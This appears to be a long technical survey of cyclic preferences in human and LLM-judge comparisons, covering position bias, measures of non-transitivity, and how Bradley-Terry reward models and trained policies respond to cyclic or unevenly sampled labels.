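Most datasets of human preferences between chatbot responses, including Nvidia's HelpSteer3, have only two responses per prompt. Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to two anonymous models at once and vote for the better one, also collects only two. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that over 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes by January 2024. Each vote belongs to its own conversation, so nobody compared a third response to the same prompt.

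*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) came closer, with answers from six models to each of 80 questions. The model judges compared every pair of answers, but the 58 human labelers cast only about 3,000 votes. Each labeler averaged roughly 52 votes, spread over at least 20 randomly chosen questions, so one person had little chance to compare all three pairs in a triad.

Even very large datasets may not reveal cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions, enough for many questions to have three or more answers. But at least 95% of the preferences come from discussion sites such as Reddit. The dataset they were taken from counted one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still had a higher score. Since each comment has a single score and the preferred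 comment always has the higher one, these preferences can never form a cycle.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists. Researchers sometimes construct cyclic examples instead. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* derives artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a model rated four responses per prompt.

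### Cycles between models in human votes

Chatbot Arena has no triads of responses, but it has enough votes to compare the models themselves. A cycle between models can arise without a cycle between responses. Suppose everyone ranks three models' answers in the order X, Y, Z on coding questions, Y, Z, X on essays and Z, X, Y on mathematics. If each kind of prompt is equally common, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in two thirds of votes. Yet no single prompt has a cycle, and a reward model that takes the prompt as input could fit every vote.

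*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines seven datasets of human votes comparing models and finds cycles in four of them, covering text, images, video and visual questions. In one set of image models, B beats D with 52% of votes, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%. Margins this small could easily be noise, which the paper does not test for. In three of the datasets, including the Chatbot Arena votes, a pair of models needed only one comparison to be included, so a single vote could complete a cycle. In all seven datasets, one model still beat every other.

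Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, did test for noise. Xing analyzed 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. Xing converted the win rates to log odds and split them into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part, much as Zwicker splits a ranking. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares. In 2,000 simulated datasets where each model had a fixed score, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of the datasets.

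This is fairly good evidence that no single score per model fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is tiny. The best scores lose about 0.003 bits of information per vote, and Xing attributes more than half of that loss to noise. No individual cycle stands out, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level if ties count as half a win for each model. Xing also shows that the excess can arise without any actual cycles if people examine some pairs more carefully than others.

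## Cycles in judgments made by language models

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* notes that many developers now use model judges both to label training data and to evaluate finished models. Cycles in a judge's verdicts can therefore end up in the data that trains other models. Model judges are also much easier to study than human raters, because a researcher can ask for all three pairs in a triad, in both orders and as often as necessary. If each comparison starts a new conversation, the judge can't remember its earlier verdicts. There are therefore far more measurements for model judges than for people, but researchers have counted different things.

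### Strict cycles and violations with ties

If a judge must always choose a response, only a full cycle can violate transitivity. If it can also return a tie, a triad has 27 possible outcomes, and 14 of them are violations:

| Verdicts on the three pairs | Possible outcomes | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| No tie | 8 | 2 |
| One tie | 12 | 6 |
| Two ties | 6 | 6 |
| Three ties | 1 | 0 |

Only the two violations in the first row are *strict cycles*. A judge that picked at random among the three verdicts would violate transitivity 52% of the time but produce a strict cycle only 7% of the time. A violation rate that includes ties can therefore be high even when strict cycles are rare.

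Ties can also appear when the judge never declares one. Model judges often favour whichever response comes first (or second) in the prompt, which is called *position bias*. Many researchers therefore ask for each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count violations with and without ties in a single measure, the *non-transitivity ratio*. For $n$ responses to a prompt, it is the share of all sets of $k$ responses that contain at least one violation:

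$$\mathrm{NTR}_k=\frac{V_k}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $V_k$ is the number of sets with a violation. A set of four responses contains four triads and a set of five contains ten, so the ratio rises with $k$ even though the verdicts are the same. In one of their tests, Llama-3.1-70B had a violation in 18.3% of sets of three and 44.7% of sets of four.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, treat a tie as a preference in both directions, so two ties and one preference also count as a cycle. Before ranking models, they rewrite each prompt in several ways and discard the versions that produce too many cycles. This may mostly discard prompts on which the models are evenly matched, since judges are most likely to return ties on those prompts.

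### Judging one attribute at a time

As with the designers, cycles from trade-offs should be rarer when a judge considers only one attribute. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* compares the two cases on responses from UltraFeedback. When judging overall quality, Llama-3 8B was intransitive on 10.8% of samples and Llama-3 70B on 7.6%. When they judged only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%.

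Both rates fell by about a fifth. This is limited evidence that most of the violations had nothing to do with weighing one attribute against another, because the test doesn't isolate a single attribute very well. A prompt may contain several instructions, and a response can follow one and neglect another. The judges may also have taken other qualities into account. In another experiment in the same paper, judges that were supposed to assess only formatting often preferred the response with the more assertive tone, even though both responses followed the formatting instructions equally well. The definition of a violation may also include ties. If ties cause most of the violations, removing every trade-off would hardly change the total.

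*TrustJudge* includes a similar test with separate prompts for factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B judged responses to 120 questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Averaged over the three attributes, 17% to 20% of triads contained a violation. For Llama-3.1-70B, 44.7% of sets of four contained one, compared with 7.2% when it judged overall quality in the paper's main experiment. The two experiments used different questions and responses, so the higher rate may not be due to judging attributes separately. Still, the test shows that a judge can violate transitivity often without being asked to trade one attribute off against another.

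Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, did not allow ties, so their rates are for strict cycles. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles, one criterion at a time. "Consistency" here means that the summary agrees with the article:

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
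| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Random guessing would make 25% of triads cyclic. A judge with a fixed ranking and an equal chance of error on every pair would produce the rates in the table with an error rate between 1% and 5%.

Gupta and Kumar stress that these averages hide a problem, because between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. However, much of this is to be expected even when cycles are rare, because eight summaries contain 56 triads. If each triad had an independent 0.8% chance of being cyclic, 36% of articles would have a cycle, which is close to the 33% found for Llama-3.1-70B on coherence. At Mistral-Small-3.1's rate of 4.1%, 90% of articles would have a cycle, but only 50% did, because its cycles were concentrated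 in fewer articles. In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triads were cyclic. Random guessing would produce 14 on average, so the judge probably couldn't tell those summaries apart.

Gupta and Kumar report asking each question three times, but they don't mention swapping the order of the two summaries. If the summaries always appeared in the same order, position bias could have hidden some cycles. A judge that always chose the first summary would rank the summaries by their place in the list, without any cycles.

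### How position bias produces violations

Position bias can cause violations of transitivity even if the judge gives each response a single score. Let $d$ be the score of response A minus the score of response B, and let $b$ be a bonus for whichever response comes first. The judge chooses A with probability $\sigma(d+b)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when A comes second.

Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the bonus is 1.5, and the judge always chooses the response with the higher total. When the judge compares the responses scoring 2 and 1, or those scoring 1 and 0, it chooses whichever comes first, because the bonus is larger than the difference in their scores. If contradictory verdicts count as a tie, both pairs tie. But the response scoring 2 beats the one scoring 0 in both orders, because they are two points apart. The bonus therefore works like a threshold for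 ignoring small differences.

Averaging the two probabilities works better than comparing the two verdicts. The average exceeds one half when $\sigma(d+b)>1-\sigma(d-b)=\sigma(b-d)$, which is true exactly when $d>0$. So if the bonus is the same for every pair, the average always favours the response with the higher score, and there can be no strict cycle. But a large bonus pushes the averages towards 50%. With $b=4$, a lead of 1 gives an average of 52.0% and a lead of 2 gives 55.8%. If an average between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, the three responses again produce two ties and one preference.

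Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this band for ties. They studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of one baseline model. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both long superseded, judged answers to 805 prompts, and Xu and colleagues averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders. The following table shows the share of prompts with a violation for four sets of three models, depending on how far apart the models were on AlpacaEval:

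| Gap between 1st and 2nd model, then 2nd and 3rd | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Large, small | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Small, large | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Small, small | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

With the tie band, GPT-3.5-Turbo had between two and six times as many violations as GPT-4-Turbo. Without it, both judges had similarly few violations. On more than 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences when the order of the responses changed, so its pattern of violations is what a large position bonus would produce.

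Without the tie band, GPT-4-Turbo's violations were more than ten times as common when all three models were close as when both gaps were large. Across all sets of three among the study's 20 models, violations were also most frequent when the models had similar win rates.

For the three close models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences on all three pairs stayed the same on 217 prompts when the order of the answers changed. Only one of these prompts had a strict cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one, and suggest that the judge's hidden criteria may work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are similar. For these three models, only one prompt supports that suggestion. The evidence for position bias is also less direct than it looks, because verdicts that change with the order tend to be close calls, which produce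 cycles for other reasons too. A constant bias cannot explain the 22 cycles, since averaging would have removed it. They must come from a bias that varies between pairs, random variation, or cyclic preferences between nearly equal answers.

Xu and colleagues also compared averaging over both orders with picking one order at random. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced violations by 17% to 44%. This is better evidence that position bias matters, although averaging several answers also reduces other kinds of noise.

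Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict raised the number of prompts on which all three preferences stayed the same when the order changed, from 217 to 301. It also raised the number of violations, from 68 to 153 with the tie band and from 23 to 47 without it. If position bias were the whole explanation, violations should have fallen. Reasoning may make the judge commit firmly to one side of a close call when it would otherwise have given a probability near 50%. A checklist of questions about the answer reduced violations only from 68 to 64.

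*TrustJudge* likewise reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama-3.1-8B, had violations in 44.6% of sets of four, compared with 20.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics made the model worse at judging.

### Removing the ties

Wang and colleagues think most violations start with ambiguous ties, so they replace the rule that records a tie when the judge's two verdicts contradict each other. Their method adds the judge's probabilities for each outcome across both orders of the responses and returns the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, and B gets the rest. The old rule would record a tie, but the new one chooses A by 1.3 to 0.7.

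They tested it on answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The table gives the non-transitivity ratio for sets of four and the share of verdicts that exactly matched a reference checked by people:

| Judge | Violations before | Violations after | Matches before | Matches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
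| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

For sets of five, the ratios fell from 15–55% to 4–18%. An alternative version, which keeps the verdict from whichever order the judge's model assigns a higher probability as text, was nearly as effective.

The large drop suggests that most of the original violations came from the rule for handling contradictions. The improvement in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a tie counts as wrong when the reference prefers one response, so replacing ties with coin tosses would also raise the number of matches. The ratio doesn't separate strict cycles from other violations, so it's unclear how many of the remaining violations are cycles.

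### Close pairs and order-proof cycles

Brocai and Becker did separate them in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026). Six judges from the GPT-5.4, Ministral and Gemma 3 families compared school texts for how easy they are to understand, and student essays for quality. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

No judge produced a strict cycle on either task. In at most 4.9% of triads, a judge preferred A to B and B to C but rated A and C as tied. The other violations, with two ties and one preference, ranged from 3.6% of triads for Ministral-3-14B to 29.3% for Gemma-3-4B, both on the essays. Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, the rate of violations correlated at 0.93 with how often the judge's verdicts changed with the order of presentation.

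Brocai and Becker conclude that violations of transitivity are largely another measure of indecision on close pairs. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts support this. For example, it gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the school texts that teachers had rated furthest apart, but for only 66% of those rated closest. The correlation of 0.93 adds little support, because their rule for ties nearly guarantees a high correlation. Every triad with exactly two ties is a violation. If ties fell at random on 20% of pairs, $3\times0.2^2\times0.8=9.6\%$ of triads would have exactly two. GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself on 20% of the pairs of school texts, and 9.5% of its triads had two ties and one preference.

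The absence of strict cycles is more informative. A triad counted as a strict cycle only if it was cyclic in the same direction in both presentation orders. This is the same test proposed earlier for human raters, and random guessing rarely produces such a cycle. However, the published percentages are consistent with only about 240 triads per judge and task, so a judge could have a strict cycle rate of up to about 1% and still show none in a sample this small. Ease of understanding is also a fairly narrow criterion, which leaves less room for trade-offs than overall quality does.

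### Leaderboards and priority lists

AlpacaEval ranks models by comparing them with a single baseline, on the assumption that the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking. To test this, Xu and colleagues used each of their 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank with every baseline. On average, 61% kept the same rank from one baseline to another.

This happened even though GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, averaged over all prompts, contained no cycle between models. In such a cycle, one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. One appeared when Xu and colleagues used a single verdict for each comparison, with the two responses in random order: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

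A ranking can depend on the baseline even if the judge is perfectly transitive. Suppose one model's answers always score 5, while another's score 9 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest. Against a baseline that always scores 4, the first model wins every time and the second wins half the time. Against a baseline that always scores 6, the first model never wins and the second still wins half the time. The order of the two models reverses even though each answer's score is fixed. The unstable rankings are therefore only weak evidence of cycles, though they are a good reason to avoid relying on a single baseline.

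Xu and colleagues instead compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With an adjustment for answer length, the Kendall correlation with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, which means that 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in the wrong order, down from 17. Some of this gain may come simply from having 19 opponents per model instead of one. A tournament with fewer comparisons, which mostly pairs models of similar strength, gave almost the same result.

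In other settings, the things being ranked are people. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three small models decide which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should see first. They measured strict cycles with the *coefficient of consistency*, introduced by Kendall and Smith:

$$\zeta=1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

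Here $T$ is the number of cyclic triads and $T_{\max}$ is the largest possible number. With many items, at most about a quarter of triads can be cyclic, so $\zeta$ is close to $1-4r$, where $r$ is the share of triads that are cyclic. If 5% of triads are cyclic, $\zeta$ is about 0.8.

Pokharel and colleagues found that $r$ stayed roughly constant as they included more people. They contrast this with a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced items, where $r$ falls in proportion to $1/n^2$ as the number of items $n$ grows. This contrast is weak evidence about whether the judges had a single ranking. They drew the smaller groups at random from the full set, and a random subset has the same expected share of cyclic triads as the whole. Adding more households from the same city also doesn't extend the range of scores the way each new item does in their Bradley-Terry model, where most triads come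 to contain items that are far apart.

Their comparison of the three models is more useful because it shows that a low rate of cycles does not guarantee a reproducible ranking. Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B, which had the most cycles on three of them, gave the most similar rankings when they repeated the procedure with new samples of pairs. A low rate of cycles does not guarantee a good ranking either, since a judge that put households in alphabetical order would have no cycles.

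Brocai and Becker make the opposite point, that a judge with many violations can still rank well. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in both orders for only 22% of the pairs of school texts, while GPT-5.4-nano did so for 78%, yet their rankings correlated almost equally with the teachers' ratings (0.68 and 0.69). In a Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict between two items whose scores differ by $\Delta$ changes the log-likelihood by exactly $|\Delta|$, so contradictions between nearly equal items have little effect on the fit. How often a judge kept its verdict on the most distant pairs predicted the accuracy of its ranking much better (correlation 0.90) than its rate of violations did (−0.61, not statistically significant with only 12 data points).

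### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose instead that a model switches between several rankings, each of which is transitive, much like the human rater whose priorities shift. Language models learn from the writing of millions of people and often from the labels of many raters, so they could plausibly have absorbed more than one set of priorities.

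Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders, and repeated each question. None of the tasks involved comparing AI responses.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the choices. If every item has a fixed score, and each choice adds independent noise of the same kind to both scores, the choices satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. They measured the average shortfall from this condition and simulated how large it would be with one ranking. The real shortfall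 was significantly larger than the simulated one for nearly every combination of model and task. A constant position bias could not cause this, because the probability averaged over both presentation orders still depends only on the difference in scores.

The condition is much stricter than the absence of cycles, and a model can violate it even if its majority choices rank all the items. The test therefore doesn't contradict Brocai and Becker's finding of no strict cycles. Chawla and colleagues do give one example of a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

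Their alternative model allows up to five rankings. In ranking $k$, item $i$ has the score $\theta_{ik}$, and the model uses that ranking with probability $\pi_k$:

$$P(i\succ j)=\sum_{k}\pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

The term $\alpha_k$ is the chance of ignoring the scores and choosing at random, which allows for indecision. Chawla and colleagues use $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k)$ to summarise how many rankings are needed to describe a model's judgments. It equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 5 if five rankings share it equally. The estimate was between 1.0 and 1.1 in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, and between 1.6 and 4.9 in the others. The higher estimates are less certain, since the method became less reliable on simulated data with five rankings, and four of the 28 fits did not converge properly.

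To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. They repeated this until they had predicted every pair. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ranking, with or without random choices. They show the margins, in squared error, only on a graph. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The result for city populations counts slightly against the theory, because OLMo 3 7B seemed to need almost five rankings for them.

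The city comparisons also show that an extra ranking does not have to reflect a different set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the one it used most. Among triads that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. Chawla and colleagues call this pattern structured confusion. A judge that sometimes recalls the wrong figure for the Earth's tilt could produce the same pattern when it compares explanations of the seasons.

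These results are good evidence against the view that every inconsistency is position bias or indecision around one ranking. They don't rule out cyclic preferences, because Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture of rankings with a model that allows cycles. Every mixture of rankings satisfies the triangle inequalities, so checking them would be a useful next step. The data also can't show whether a ranking lasts longer than one verdict, since each answer concerned a single pair.

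When language models judge text, the recorded violations of transitivity seem to come mainly from indecision, much of which position bias turns into ties. Firm cyclic preferences seem rare, at least among ordinary responses. Counting wins on three unrelated attributes would produce a cycle in 5.6% of triads, but GPT-4-Turbo had only one cycle among the 217 prompts where its preferences stayed the same when the responses were reordered. Those prompts exclude close calls, however, and trade-offs are most likely to cause cycles among responses of similar overall quality. Tversky chose gambles and applicants whose attributes conflicted, but none of these studies used responses selected in that way. A more demanding test would give judges many triads like the three explanations of the seasons and look for cycles that remain when the responses are reordered.

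## What a scalar reward model does with cyclic data

Training a reward model on cyclic labels runs normally and gives no warning. It finds the rewards that make the labels most probable, even if no rewards fit them well. Those rewards depend on how strong the preferences are and, less obviously, on how often labelers compared each pair.

### The odds around a triad

The odds of A over B are the chance that a rater chooses A divided by the chance that the rater chooses B. Under the Bradley-Terry model they equal $e^{r(A)-r(B)}$. Multiplying the odds around a triad cancels every reward:

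$$\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}\cdot\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)}\cdot\frac{P(C\succ A)}{P(A\succ C)}=1$$

In the majority cycle over the seasons responses, each preference has a two-thirds majority, so each has odds of 2 to 1, and the product of the three is 8. No set of rewards can reproduce these odds. Xing also proves the converse, that if the product is 1 around every loop of compared pairs, including loops of more than three responses, then some set of rewards fits all the odds exactly.

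*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) points out that exchange rates obey the same rule. If a trader can change dollars into euros, euros into yen, and yen back into more dollars than they started with, no set of prices for the three currencies is consistent with all three rates.

When no rewards fit the data exactly, the best-fitting ones make each response's expected number of wins under the model equal to its number of wins in the data. Suppose the three preferences in a cycle are equally strong and labelers compared each pair equally often. Each response then won half of its comparisons, so the three rewards must be equal, and the model gives each response a 50% chance of beating either of the others. It would do the same if labelers could not tell the responses apart, so one cannot tell from the rewards alone whether labelers were indifferent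 or had strong cyclic preferences.

A model with unequal rewards can get at most two of the three pairs right, because getting all three right would require the rewards to form a cycle. The Bradley-Terry loss favours equal rewards instead. If the cycle is unanimous, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 get two pairs right at an average loss of 0.92 per label. Equal rewards have an average loss of only 0.69, because they avoid the large loss from a confident wrong prediction on the third pair.

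*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trained reward models on four datasets of artificial cycles between attributes such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Three reached about 62% or 63% accuracy, just under the two-thirds ceiling, and the fourth reached 50.0%, the same as guessing. Both results are consistent with how rankings fit a cycle. Of the six ways to rank three responses, three agree with a given cycle on two pairs and three agree on only one, so a model that ordered each triad arbitrarily would average 50%.

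### When labelers compare some pairs more often

Real datasets rarely contain every pair equally often. Suppose labelers produced these 250 labels:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | A won all 100 |
| B and C | 100 | B won all 100 |
| C and A | 50 | C won all 50 |

A won 100 comparisons and lost 50, C won 50 and lost 100, and B won and lost 100. By symmetry, B's reward lies halfway between the other two. Let $d$ be the gap between A and B, which is also the gap between B and C. The log-likelihood of the labels is

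$$L(d)=200\log\sigma(d)+50\log\sigma(-2d)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $2\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)=\sigma(2d)$. With $t=e^d$, this becomes

$$t^3-t^2-2=0$$

The solution is $t\approx1.696$, so $d\approx0.528$. The model gives A a 63% chance of beating B and B a 63% chance of beating C. Its strongest prediction, a 74% chance that A beats C, is the only one that picks the wrong winner, since C beat A every time.

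The only thing that put A at the top is the smaller number of comparisons between C and A. The next table keeps the preferences unanimous and the other two pairs at 100 comparisons each:

| Comparisons of C and A | Model's ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A, B, C | 63% | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | all equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | C, B, A | 40% | 40% | 70% |

In the last row, the model gets two of the three pairs wrong, even though the ranking C, A, B would get two right. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would give the same rewards.

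Munos and colleagues generalize this result, proving that the best-fitting rewards depend on which responses the labelers saw whenever no Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences exactly. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) finds the same for Elo, the system that rates chess players by adjusting a single score after each game. When results between players are intransitive, the final scores are still unique, but they depend on who plays whom.

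Such an imbalance can arise unplanned, because developers often draw the responses from the model they are training. A model that writes B half the time, and A and C a quarter of the time each, produces the three pairs in exactly the proportions 100, 100 and 50. The fitted reward model then gives the highest reward to A, the response that beats the most common one. After training on those rewards, the model mostly writes A. If it still writes B and C occasionally, and the developer fits a new reward model only to fresh pairs, C gets the highest reward. Repeated training can therefore move the model from A to C to B and back to A. Munos and colleagues warn more generally that a reward model goes out of date as the policy changes and must be retrained.

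### From a small reward gap to a near-certain response

The trained policy can turn this accident of sampling into near-certainty. In the formula that Raheja and Pochhi give for the best policy, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses that were equally likely before training is $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. In the first example, A leads C by $2d\approx1.056$. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is

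$$e^{1.056/0.1}\approx39{,}000$$

If B was also equally likely at the start, the policy now writes A 99.5% of the time and C almost never. If labelers had compared C with A 200 times instead of 50, the policy would have written C about 4,400 times as often as A.

Unanimous cycles are an extreme case. If each preference had only a two-thirds majority, as in the seasons example, the same 100, 100 and 50 comparisons would give A a 58% chance of beating C. The best policy would still favour A by about 29 to 1, even though two thirds of the raters prefer C. In practice, training may stop well before it reaches the best policy, which would make the ratios smaller but wouldn't change which response the policy favours.

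### A ranking part and a cyclic part

An analyst can check whether the data contain a cycle and also measure how much of the data no scores can explain. The usual method, HodgeRank, comes from Jiang and colleagues. It starts with a number for how strongly raters prefer one response to the other in each pair, such as the log odds. It then uses weighted least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit these numbers. The score differences are the ranking part, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

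For a triad whose pairs all have the same number of comparisons, this takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose raters choose A over B 65% of the time, B over C 65% of the time, and C over A 57% of the time. The log odds are about 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Their average around the triad, 0.5, is the cyclic part, and subtracting it leaves the ranking part:

| Preference | Observed log odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
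|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C over A | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Rewards of 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C produce the ranking part exactly. Xing shows that when log odds are small, the Bradley-Terry model learns almost exactly these rewards and discards the rest. In this example, the model would give A a 55% chance of beating C, although raters prefer C.

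The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add. The squares of the observed log odds sum to 0.81, of which the ranking part supplies 0.06 and the cyclic part 0.75. The cyclic share is therefore 93%, and the scalar model predicts these labels hardly better than a coin toss. Xing also derives that, for small log odds, discarding the cyclic part adds a loss per label of about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part. Here that is 0.031 nats, or 0.045 bits. For the Chatbot Arena votes, the predicted loss was 0.0038 bits per vote, close to the actual 0.0034.

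*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* works out when a cyclic part produces an actual cycle among three equally spaced items. Let $g$ be the gap in score between neighbours and $c$ the cyclic part:

- If $g<c/2$, the preferences form a cycle. In the table, $g=0.1$ and $c=0.5$.
- If $g>c/2$, the preferences are transitive, but A may beat C less often than it beats B.
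- If $g>2c$, A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C, as strong stochastic transitivity requires.
- Only if $c=0$ do scores fit exactly.

A large enough ranking part therefore hides the cycle. The same is true in Zwicker's split of voters' rankings, where the ranking part depends only on the Borda count, which gives each candidate points for its place in every ranking.

The cyclic part of a rater's preferences can make a scalar model reverse a preference even when the majorities form no cycle. In Xing's example, A is worth 2 to the rater, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The rater easily sees that B is better than C but finds A hard to compare with either. With one choice of numbers, the rater chooses A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. Each majority favors the response worth more, so there is no cycle. But with equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley-Terry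 model ranks B above A.

This happens because, as Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, the scores follow each response's average win rate under equal sampling. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, because B beats C decisively. So a developer who finds no cycles in a dataset can't conclude that a scalar model will rank the responses correctly.

Unequal sampling also changes the split. In a triad, if one pair has half as many comparisons as each of the others, its cyclic part is twice as large, because least squares gives that pair less weight. With two-thirds majorities, all three log odds are 0.69. If the pairs have 100, 100 and 50 comparisons, the cyclic part is 0.52 for the first two and 1.04 for C over A. The ranking part for A over B is then 0.17, close to the gap of 0.168 from the exact fit.

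With more than three responses, the same calculation shows where the inconsistencies are. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Most of the cyclic part comes from triads of similar foods, so a ranking is reliable between the groups but not within them. If some pairs have not been compared, longer loops can also be inconsistent even though every complete triad is consistent.

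Jiang and colleagues call the size of the leftover part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. Pokharel and colleagues use the number of cyclic triads as a simpler certificate, reasoning that the more cycles a method has to resolve, the more its ranking depends on how it resolves them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds both parts into a neural preference model.

### The case for keeping scalar rewards

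If cycles are rare or mostly mistakes, discarding the cyclic part is an advantage. A model flexible enough to represent a cycle can also learn one from a few wrong labels, while a scalar model has to average those labels with everything else it has learned about the responses.

Tang and colleagues found strong support for simple models in data from seven games and sports and from Chatbot Arena. A statistical test rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets, but on seven of them, a system that relies mainly on one score per player predicted best. In tennis, the best such system had an average loss of 0.621, compared with 0.637 for a system that gives each player several numbers and can therefore represent cycles. Using only each pair's past results gave 0.682, not much better than the 0.693 from guessing.

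They explain this by dividing the loss into two sources: the error that remains even with the best possible parameters, which is smaller for flexible models, and the error from learning those parameters, which is larger for flexible models when data are sparse. The exception among the eight datasets was the card game Hearthstone, where the systems that can represent cycles made the best predictions. That dataset has only 27 types of deck and thousands of games for each.

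Preference datasets are even sparser than tennis results, since many responses appear in only one comparison. This favours scalar rewards, though less than the tennis figures suggest, because a neural reward model reads the text and can apply what it learns from one response to another, whereas a tennis rating starts from nothing for each new player. Chatbot Arena has about 23,000 votes per model, so lack of data is not the problem there. The best scalar system still had a loss of 0.6602, compared with 0.6611 for the system that gives each model several numbers. There seems to be very little cyclic structure to learn between whole models, although votes at that level could hide cycles between responses to a single prompt.

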